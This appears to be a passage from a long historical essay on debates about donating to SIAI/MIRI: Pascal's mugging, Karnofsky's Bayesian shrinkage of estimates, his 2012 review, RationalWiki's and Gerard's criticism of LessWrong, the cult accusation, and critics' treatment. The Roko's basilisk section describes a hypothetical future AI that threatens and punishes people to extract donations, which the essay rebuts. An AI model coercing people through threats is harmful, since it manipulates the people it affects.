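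Baez's critics cited a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Baez replied that the conditions don't hold for someone changing careers, who can't list all the options or rank them. An easier defence was also available to him, because the theorem doesn't require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. A person can consistently prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. But that preference means counting the ten-millionth life for less than the first, which many people who give to charity would not accept.

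The interview also makes Yudkowsky's position seem less tidy than he later described it. He told Baez that even a large chance of saving many more of the world's species was "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of preventing extinction or the wrong sort of self-improving AI. One commenter went further and wrote that the good that would follow a successful Singularity would always outweigh the tiny probability of getting there. When Yudkowsky asked in 2013 who believed in Pascal's mugging, at least one such person had already commented on this interview. Baez said that talking to Yudkowsky had helped persuade him to give up environmentalism "in the customary sense" and look for something new that used his mathematics.

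### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky tried to explain what was wrong with the multiplication. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he began by comparing a restaurant whose three reviews average five stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second, although its score is lower. BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three perfect reviews scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

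He proposed doing the same with charities. Suppose that before looking at any estimate, a donor believes that the true value *v* of an action follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. This belief is called a prior. An estimate *X* then arrives with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is *s*. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each *v* is proportional to the prior times the chance of getting *X* if *v* is true:

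$$p(v \mid X) \propto e^{-v^2/2} \times e^{-(X-v)^2/2s^2}$$

The result is another bell curve, and its mean is at the value of *v* that makes the combined exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-v + \frac{X-v}{s^2} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. When the error is as large as the estimate, *X*, the adjusted value is just under 1/*X*, so more extravagant claims get lower values. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common reply that even a 99.99% chance of being wrong leaves an expected value of 0.0001*X*. If *X* is a million, that calculation gives 100, while his formula gives about one millionth.

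Much of this comes from the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives a value of 1,000 or more a probability smaller than 10<sup>-200,000</sup>, so the donor has all but ruled out an extremely valuable action before seeing any evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had co-founded the charity adviser Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution suited cases like the mugger's. Another reader showed how much the choice of prior matters for ordinary charities. Starting from a published estimate of $100 a life for treating a parasitic disease, he calculated that the prior expectation was about $4,500 a life if charities' results varied over four orders of magnitude, but only $260 if they varied over one.

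Karnofsky admitted that he trusted his intuitions more than the framework. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said in the comments that he meant the formula to show that naive estimates mislead, and that it was much harder to use in an actual calculation. The optimizer's curse, described in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is a simpler argument for the same caution: a donor who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that has been overestimated, and the effect is larger for speculative options.

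MIRI funded a long reply, which appeared on LessWrong in 2013. It uses an imaginary charity whose return is 0, 1 or 100, with prior probabilities of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.0001. Before any research, the return of 1 adds 0.5 to the expected value and the return of 100 adds only 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. A study then reports a return of 100. Such a study finds the true return half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 when that is the true return. The ratio becomes 50 to 4, so the return of 1 still matters more, which was Karnofsky's point. But if the return of 100 had started with a probability of 1 in 100, it would now count for eight times as much as the return of 1. The reply's main argument was that nobody knows enough to start with the tiny probabilities Karnofsky's model implied, and that people who had used such priors in the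 past would have made false predictions.

Karnofsky answered that he had never meant to rule out charities that work on extinction. He was objecting to a charity with no strong argument that it could make a difference. He was comparing the merits of different actions, and helping a person today also has a tiny chance of enormous side effects. Yudkowsky agreed that people in his field should not argue from tiny probabilities. He said that some interventions had at least a medium chance of working and would beat the long shots, and that someone who allows a probability to be arbitrarily small has stopped caring what the facts are.

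### The 2012 review and SIAI's answer

By the time Karnofsky reviewed SIAI in May 2012, the charge of Pascal's mugging was only a small part of his case, and his main objections were about SIAI's work itself. Supporters had often told him that SIAI deserved money even if its probability of success was tiny. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and added that SIAI's most prominent people also rejected it.

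He thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, he put the chance of disaster at over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought SIAI had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. A very capable AI could work the same way, and people could use it to study the safety problem. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant to the AI that people actually built. If SIAI's work affected the risk at all, he expected the risk to increase.

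He wrote that he would find SIAI's case strong if the only doubts were about how soon AI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people, and he did not say that the danger was remote.

He was harsher about the organisation, arguing that SIAI had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of its own abilities, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money from SIAI would probably do more for its mission than donating.

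Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not clearly answered in anything SIAI had written. He put the argument about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted this response in SIAI's favour. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools that summer, partly by arguing that people who receive a plan too complicated for them to check must still trust the program that made it. Karnofsky had expected tools to remain the normal form of software, but developers have since weakened his argument by selling AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

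In a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky wrote that he had once guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI and weren't bothering to explain them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one such reason. He changed his view because he got to know AI researchers and saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That year he put the chance of AI transforming society within 20 years at 10% or more. He had come to believe that the danger was likely enough to work on, without having to accept that a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies action.

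### With the risk above 10%

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. People who choose such work probably worry more than their colleagues, but dividing his figure by ten still leaves 1%. Gregory Lewis argued in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that Pascalian worries are unlikely to apply to risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes a cause less promising but doesn't justify dismissing it. It is no longer reasonable to call the catastrophe as improbable as the mugger's threat.

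The complaint that nobody can estimate the probabilities is still partly right. Hubinger's figure and the near-zero answers that Kruel collected are all judgements, and there is no agreed method for choosing between them. But if a doner is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 20%, the two estimates differ by a factor of twenty, whereas Szabo's example involved a factor of a million. Szabo's complaint is stronger against arguments that count all the people who might ever live. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) answered a critic who doubted that anyone could tell one astronomically small reduction in risk from another when 10<sup>54</sup> future lives were supposedly at stake. It replied that the AI risk movement mostly agreed with him about such arguments and seldom used them. The puzzle itself remains. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger without magic powers asks for a pint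 of beer and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future.

The objection that a donation is unlikely to change the outcome has held up best, and a later statement by MIRI's own leaders supports it. In January 2024 they announced that research on making AI safe, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that they would focus on persuading governments and the public. A donation may also do harm, as Karnofsky feared. If the $10 million programme above has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the $1,000 donation is expected to save 800 lives instead of 8,000. If those two chances are reversed, the donation is expected to lose 800 lives.

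## RationalWiki, the charge of cultishness and the treatment of critics

RationalWiki's editors gave potential donors plenty of reasons to distrust the people behind SIAI, but they also offered more praise than the wiki's mocking tone might suggest. As of March 2021, their article *LessWrong* called the blog's best content "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful". It praised Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and recommended "rationalist taboo", in which people in an argument have to say what they mean without using the disputed word. It also credited members with unusual generosity to charity and with sometimes changing their minds when they met a good argument.

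Their main complaint was that "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." They traced the essays on bias to psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman, and suggested reading the psychologists' own books instead of the Sequences, which are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. Members also gave new names to old ideas, such as "requiredism" for compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if every event has a cause. A populariser doesn't have to be original, so borrowing is no great fault. The renaming is worse, because a reader who knows only the new word won't find what philosophers have already written about the idea, including the objections.

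The "original bits" included Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics, where he argued for the many-worlds interpretation. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Physicists disagree about this, but the editors noted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (also the March 2021 copy) that he called it a "slam dunk". They objected to his certainty and to his conclusion that his version of Bayesian reasoning should sometimes overrule ordinary scientific method. This also matters for SIAI's case, because SIAI was asking people to accept a conclusion about AI before anyone could test it.

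The editors also attacked Yudkowsky's record, noting that he had no formal training in AI and that two of his larger projects, a programming language and a website for explaining mathematics, had failed. They wrote that SIAI had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal until 2012, twelve years after its founding, which is a fair criticism of a research charity. It was less fair to count only two citations of his papers in journals archived by JSTOR, because JSTOR is strongest in the humanities and social sciences and is a poor place to look for AI research. The same article mentions that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* refers to him 15 times.

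RationalWiki's factual claims vary in accuracy. The editors put Yudkowsky's pay at about $80,000 a year, which matches what SIAI's staff told Karnofsky in 2011, but the 2021 copy still gives the figure in the present tense. They reported the verdict of Karnofsky's 2012 review correctly. However, they listed reliance on tiny probabilities among the faults he found in SIAI, when he had attributed that argument to SIAI's supporters.

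### Gerard and the wiki

A commenter in a May 2012 thread said that two LessWrong regulars, David Gerard and a user called Tetronian, were among the article's authors. In *Reliable Sources* (2024), the blogger tracingwoodgrains calls Gerard the article's primary editor and quotes an early version, which he attributes to Gerard. That version described Yudkowsky as smart and "clueful", and listed "The personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky" under the heading "The bad". Many people have edited the article since, so any particular sentence in the 2021 copy may not be Gerard's.

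Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 and posted more than 3,000 comments there over the next few years. He told its members that RationalWiki was a silly wiki that didn't matter to the wider world and was read mostly by the people who wrote it. He suggested that LessWrong could raise the general level of sanity while RationalWiki cleaned up the "toxic waste spills".

LordSnow (2012) began the thread *RationalWiki's take on LW* by asking members what they thought of the wiki and its opinion of them. A commenter called Vladimir_M replied that it was "a heavily ideological website" whose writers took the view of mainstream academia, or of the respectable centre-left on political questions, and treated anyone who disagreed as a crackpot or an extremist. When Gerard asked for examples, Vladimir_M chose the article on pseudoscience, because the wiki's front page linked to it and so nobody could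 accuse him of hunting for a bad one. He objected that the article made peer review an essential part of science, although journals had widely required it only since the Second World War and there is a peer-reviewed journal called *Homeopathy*.

Gerard answered that the wiki probably looked ideological only from an American libertarian viewpoint. He described it as "really a skeptics' wiki", admitted that many of its articles were terrible, and said that "RW loves LW really". A later commenter shared the wiki's politics but agreed that it had a strong centre-left slant. Another asked whether LessWrong's certainty about many-worlds looked just as ideological to RationalWiki's readers.

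Vladimir_M's complaint is a good reason to be careful with the wiki's verdict on SIAI. Siding with academic consensus usually gives the right answer, as he acknowledged for physics. But SIAI's central claim was that academics had overlooked something, and a writer who starts from the consensus will reject that claim whether or not it is true.

Gerard is also a long-standing administrator of Wikipedia, and the quarrel continued there. According to tracingwoodgrains, from 2014 he became the most frequent editor of the Wikipedia article on LessWrong. He removed favourable material and gave more space to two embarrassing subjects: Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, and neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up around the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Gerard had spent months helping a friend, Elizabeth Sandifer, research and edit a book that connected the two. A friend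 of a friend then wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia as a reliable source. He also added a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's members called themselves neoreactionaries, but later removed it.

In 2021 *The New York Times* published a critical article about Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular rationalist blogger. Gerard boasted that he had sent the reporter a lot of material. Wikipedia's editors then voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander.

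The account's author says he is not a disinterested observer. His evidence about the edits is strong, because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change, and the ban shows that other editors also saw a conflict of interest. His explanation of Gerard's motives as those of a spurned lover of the old internet is weaker, and several LessWrong readers said he hadn't shown this. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he had also understated the links between LessWrong and neoreaction. Gerard declined to answer him, writing, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time".

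The Wikipedia edits came too late to explain what critics thought between 2009 and 2013, but they probably influenced what later readers heard about those years. One LessWrong reader recalled looking the site up on Wikipedia before going further. He came away thinking that its members were mostly right but strangely fixated on the basilisk.

### Was it a cult?

The phrase "personality cult" had some basis. Members kept a list of "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts", jokes that credited him with superhuman powers. Yudkowsky could also sound as though he took his own importance for granted. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, by the user multifoliaterose, quotes him on what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar would take over "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would be responsible for recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. He said he knew of nobody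 else at the time who could take over his project.

The required reading and the appeals for money added to the impression of cultishness. A LessWrong page told newcomers that little else on the site would make much sense until they had read certain parts of the Sequences, a claim one member called obviously false. Yudkowsky advised people with a talent for investment banking to work on Wall Street and "transfer as much money as your mind and will permit" to SIAI. In 2012 one long-standing member wrote that a growing number of people seemed to think they had an ethical duty to sacrifice their lives to building Friendly AI. He said that in Yudkowsky's place he would have run screaming from the first of them. He thought teachers of rationality should help people reach the goals they already had, not supply new ones.

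By then Google was suggesting "cult" to people who typed in the name of the blog or of SIAI. Some members began writing "phyg" instead, which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, so that their own discussions would not strengthen the association. Members also joked about the accusation. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Phyg* reads in part "Less Wrong may or may not be a cult", with the last word crossed out and replaced by the code. The search suggestions are poor evidence that the group was a cult, because they show only that people were typing the words, and some of those people were members worried about the accusation.

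In August 2010 members had tested the charge against published checklists, in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. One said that Wikipedia listed seven sets of criteria and that movements like theirs fitted none of them. Another went through two of the lists and concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult under both. On the list by the sociologist Eileen Barker, he counted these points against the site:

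- Many members took their view of reality from Yudkowsky's essays, including conclusions whose mathematics they could not follow.
- Many had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson.
- Members drew lines between "us" and "them", especially against religious believers, and did not welcome debate about it.
- Yudkowsky was single-mindedly devoted to one goal.

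He conceded that members did not cut themselves off from society to any great extent, and that Yudkowsky did not claim divine authority.

A third member replied that most people on the site had not signed up for cryonics and that sceptical posts about it received good scores. He thought that between two and four of Barker's six criteria applied, and that only devotion to a goal applied strongly. That criterion would also fit most campaigning charities. He offered to donate $50 to a charity of his opponent's choice if Yudkowsky's salary was far above the average for researchers at comparable non-profits. Someone looked up the tax filing for 2008, found $88,610, and compared it with the median income in Yudkowsky's town, $69,000. The comparison did not settle the bet, which was about other researchers' pay.

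The exchange is evidence against the charge, because members were arguing on LessWrong about whether LessWrong was a cult. One observed that once a single person began to criticise, "critics start coming out of the woodwork", though another pointed out that cults can have critics too. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* gives a better example. It notes that the most popular post in LessWrong's history was Karnofsky's 2012 review, which advised against giving money to SIAI. Followers of a real cult would be unlikely to vote such a review to the top.

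Yudkowsky had also warned his readers about cultishness in the Sequences, where he described how admiration can reinforce itself until a group can no longer accept criticism of what it admires. He answered the accusation directly in a 2009 post called "You're calling who a cult leader?". Some members found it absurd that essays on avoiding cults had helped give the group a reputation as a cult. But a founder's warnings are weak evidence for or against the charge, because his followers can admire the warnings too.

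LessWrong's members deferred to Yudkowsky more than his record justified, but there is little sign that he controlled them. Most were scattered readers who could stop reading whenever they liked. The smaller circle around SIAI in California lived and worked much closer together, and website comments are weaker evidence about life there. One member who stayed at SIAI's house for about a week during a workshop noticed that his values had become more altruistic, though most of the change wore off after he left. Ordinary friendships can have the same effect, but a charity that asks for donations has a particular reason to be careful about influencing people this way.

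### Roko, multifoliaterose and Kruel

How members treated dissenters is better evidence of cultishness, or its absence, than how they talked about their founder. But the best-known cases are the dramatic ones, since people remember a deleted post longer than a polite reply to a critical comment. A few such cases show what could happen to a critic but not how critics were usually treated. Finding that out would require comparing the votes and replies on a sample of critical posts with those on friendly posts of similar quality.

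In July 2010 Roko, then one of the site's leading contributors, wondered whether a future Friendly AI might punish people who had understood the importance of creating it but had not given all they could. Every day without such an AI, about 150,000 people die, so an AI that wanted to save lives would have a motive to make its supporters hurry. Punishing people afterwards can't change what they did, but Roko relied on a theory of Yudkowsky's in which a good enough prediction of a decision is tied to the decision itself. The tie is like that between two copies of a calculator, which give the same answer because they carry out the same computation. If people in 2010 could predict that the AI would punish them, the prediction might make them donate, and the AI would then have a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out its threats.

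This requires people to predict in some detail how a machine that nobody knows how to build would behave, and to give in to the threat they predict. An AI gains nothing by threatening someone who will ignore the threat. Yudkowsky later said the idea would not work as Roko had described it.

At the time he reacted very differently. According to RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, he insulted Roko in a reply and wrote that posts like this might give superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Four hours later he deleted the post and all the comments, then tried to stop further discussion of the subject. Roko left and removed his thousands of contributions. He came back briefly and agreed that the post should not appear in public.

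The deletion had some logic, because if the threat can affect only people who have thought about it, publishing the idea causes the harm. But a moderator who believed that could have removed the post quietly and explained why in general terms. The insults and the ban made the idea famous and gave critics their favourite story about LessWrong.

Members were still free to criticise the deletion. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* a month later, a newcomer called the episode an extreme public relations disaster and said an outsider who knew only about this would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". A longer-standing reader agreed and said the affair had significantly lowered his estimate of SIAI's chances of success. The length of the ban is disputed. tracingwoodgrains reports that Gerard fought on Wikipedia to keep a statement implying that it lasted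 five years, while other editors said members had been discussing the subject normally well before then.

multifoliaterose, a graduate student in mathematics, got a much better reception. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* he argued that listeners keep a rough mental score for each cause. When a prominent supporter makes a claim they find incredible, the cause loses points with them even if the claim is true. He had met many clever people who dismissed the danger of human extinction because of things Yudkowsky had said. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell SIAI that they would give once it required its staff to take more care.

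He had already raised the problem with Vassar privately. As multifoliaterose understood the answer, Vassar thought that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting. This is a poor answer for a charity that needed allies, though multifoliaterose acknowledged that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him in public. Carl Shulman, who worked with SIAI, took the complaint more seriously. He accepted that SIAI had put some people off but thought it had done more good than harm.

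Nobody deleted the post. Within days, multifoliaterose published others, including one on the importance of self-doubt and one on transparency, and members voted them up. In October 2010 he published a post about his own public relations failure.

In February 2014 he added a note to the top of the original, saying that he had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI" and that his criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it had become. This was only a partial retraction, though people sometimes call it a retraction without qualification. He still considered the concerns legitimate and said only that they had mattered less than he had thought. The note is good evidence about the organisation because it comes from a critic who kept learning about it, but it does not show that he was wrong about how Yudkowsky's statements sounded to strangers.

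Kruel's relations with the community lasted longer and ended worse. In August 2010 he was a donor with questions, and in the same comment thread he asked how influential Yudkowsky's publications could be if they had failed to convince Goertzel. One member replied that "The motivated cognition here is pretty thick", meaning that Kruel was reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted. The member advised people who could not judge the arguments to "Level up first". Kruel asked what a politician should do who had to decide about funding AI research and had no time to level up. The member had compared the problem to physics, saying that he simply accepted being unable to tell which physics was correct. That did not answer Kruel's question, which was a good one, because a politician has to make a decision even without being able to judge the arguments.

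Another member voted down the accusation of motivated cognition and called it uncharitable. A third defended the accusation at length, and treated Kruel's interest in Goertzel's opinion as a sign that he did not want to accept the community's answer. This is a bad way to treat a doubter, because it is sensible for an outsider to ask whether independent experts agree. Others dismissed Goertzel because he believed in psychic phenomena, and several members objected to that as well.

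Over the next few years Kruel published his essays and interviews on his own website, along with a collection of Yudkowsky's quotations that RationalWiki's editors used as a source. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* said that various LessWrong members had followed a critic around the internet and called him a liar. It did not name the critic, but the description fits Kruel. It gave no source, and someone marked the sentence as needing one.

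In 2014 Kruel asked on LessWrong how the conflict could stop. Yudkowsky replied that Kruel could put a header on all his blog posts stating that Yudkowsky was "a decent and honest person with no ill intent", that selective quotation can make anybody look terrible, and that Kruel regretted the page. If Kruel meant this and did it, Yudkowsky would start afresh with him, but would not give him another chance after that.

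RationalWiki's editors found these terms outrageous, since most of the posts did not mention Yudkowsky. They were right that the demand was excessive, because an essay on the economics of self-improving machines does not need to vouch for anyone's character. But Yudkowsky had made the offer conditional on Kruel's agreeing with the statement, and his complaint about selective quotation had some basis, because the collection existed and other critics were using it. The two sides eventually settled for less. Most of the material about the dispute was removed, disclaimers were added where relevant, and both sides let the matter drop.
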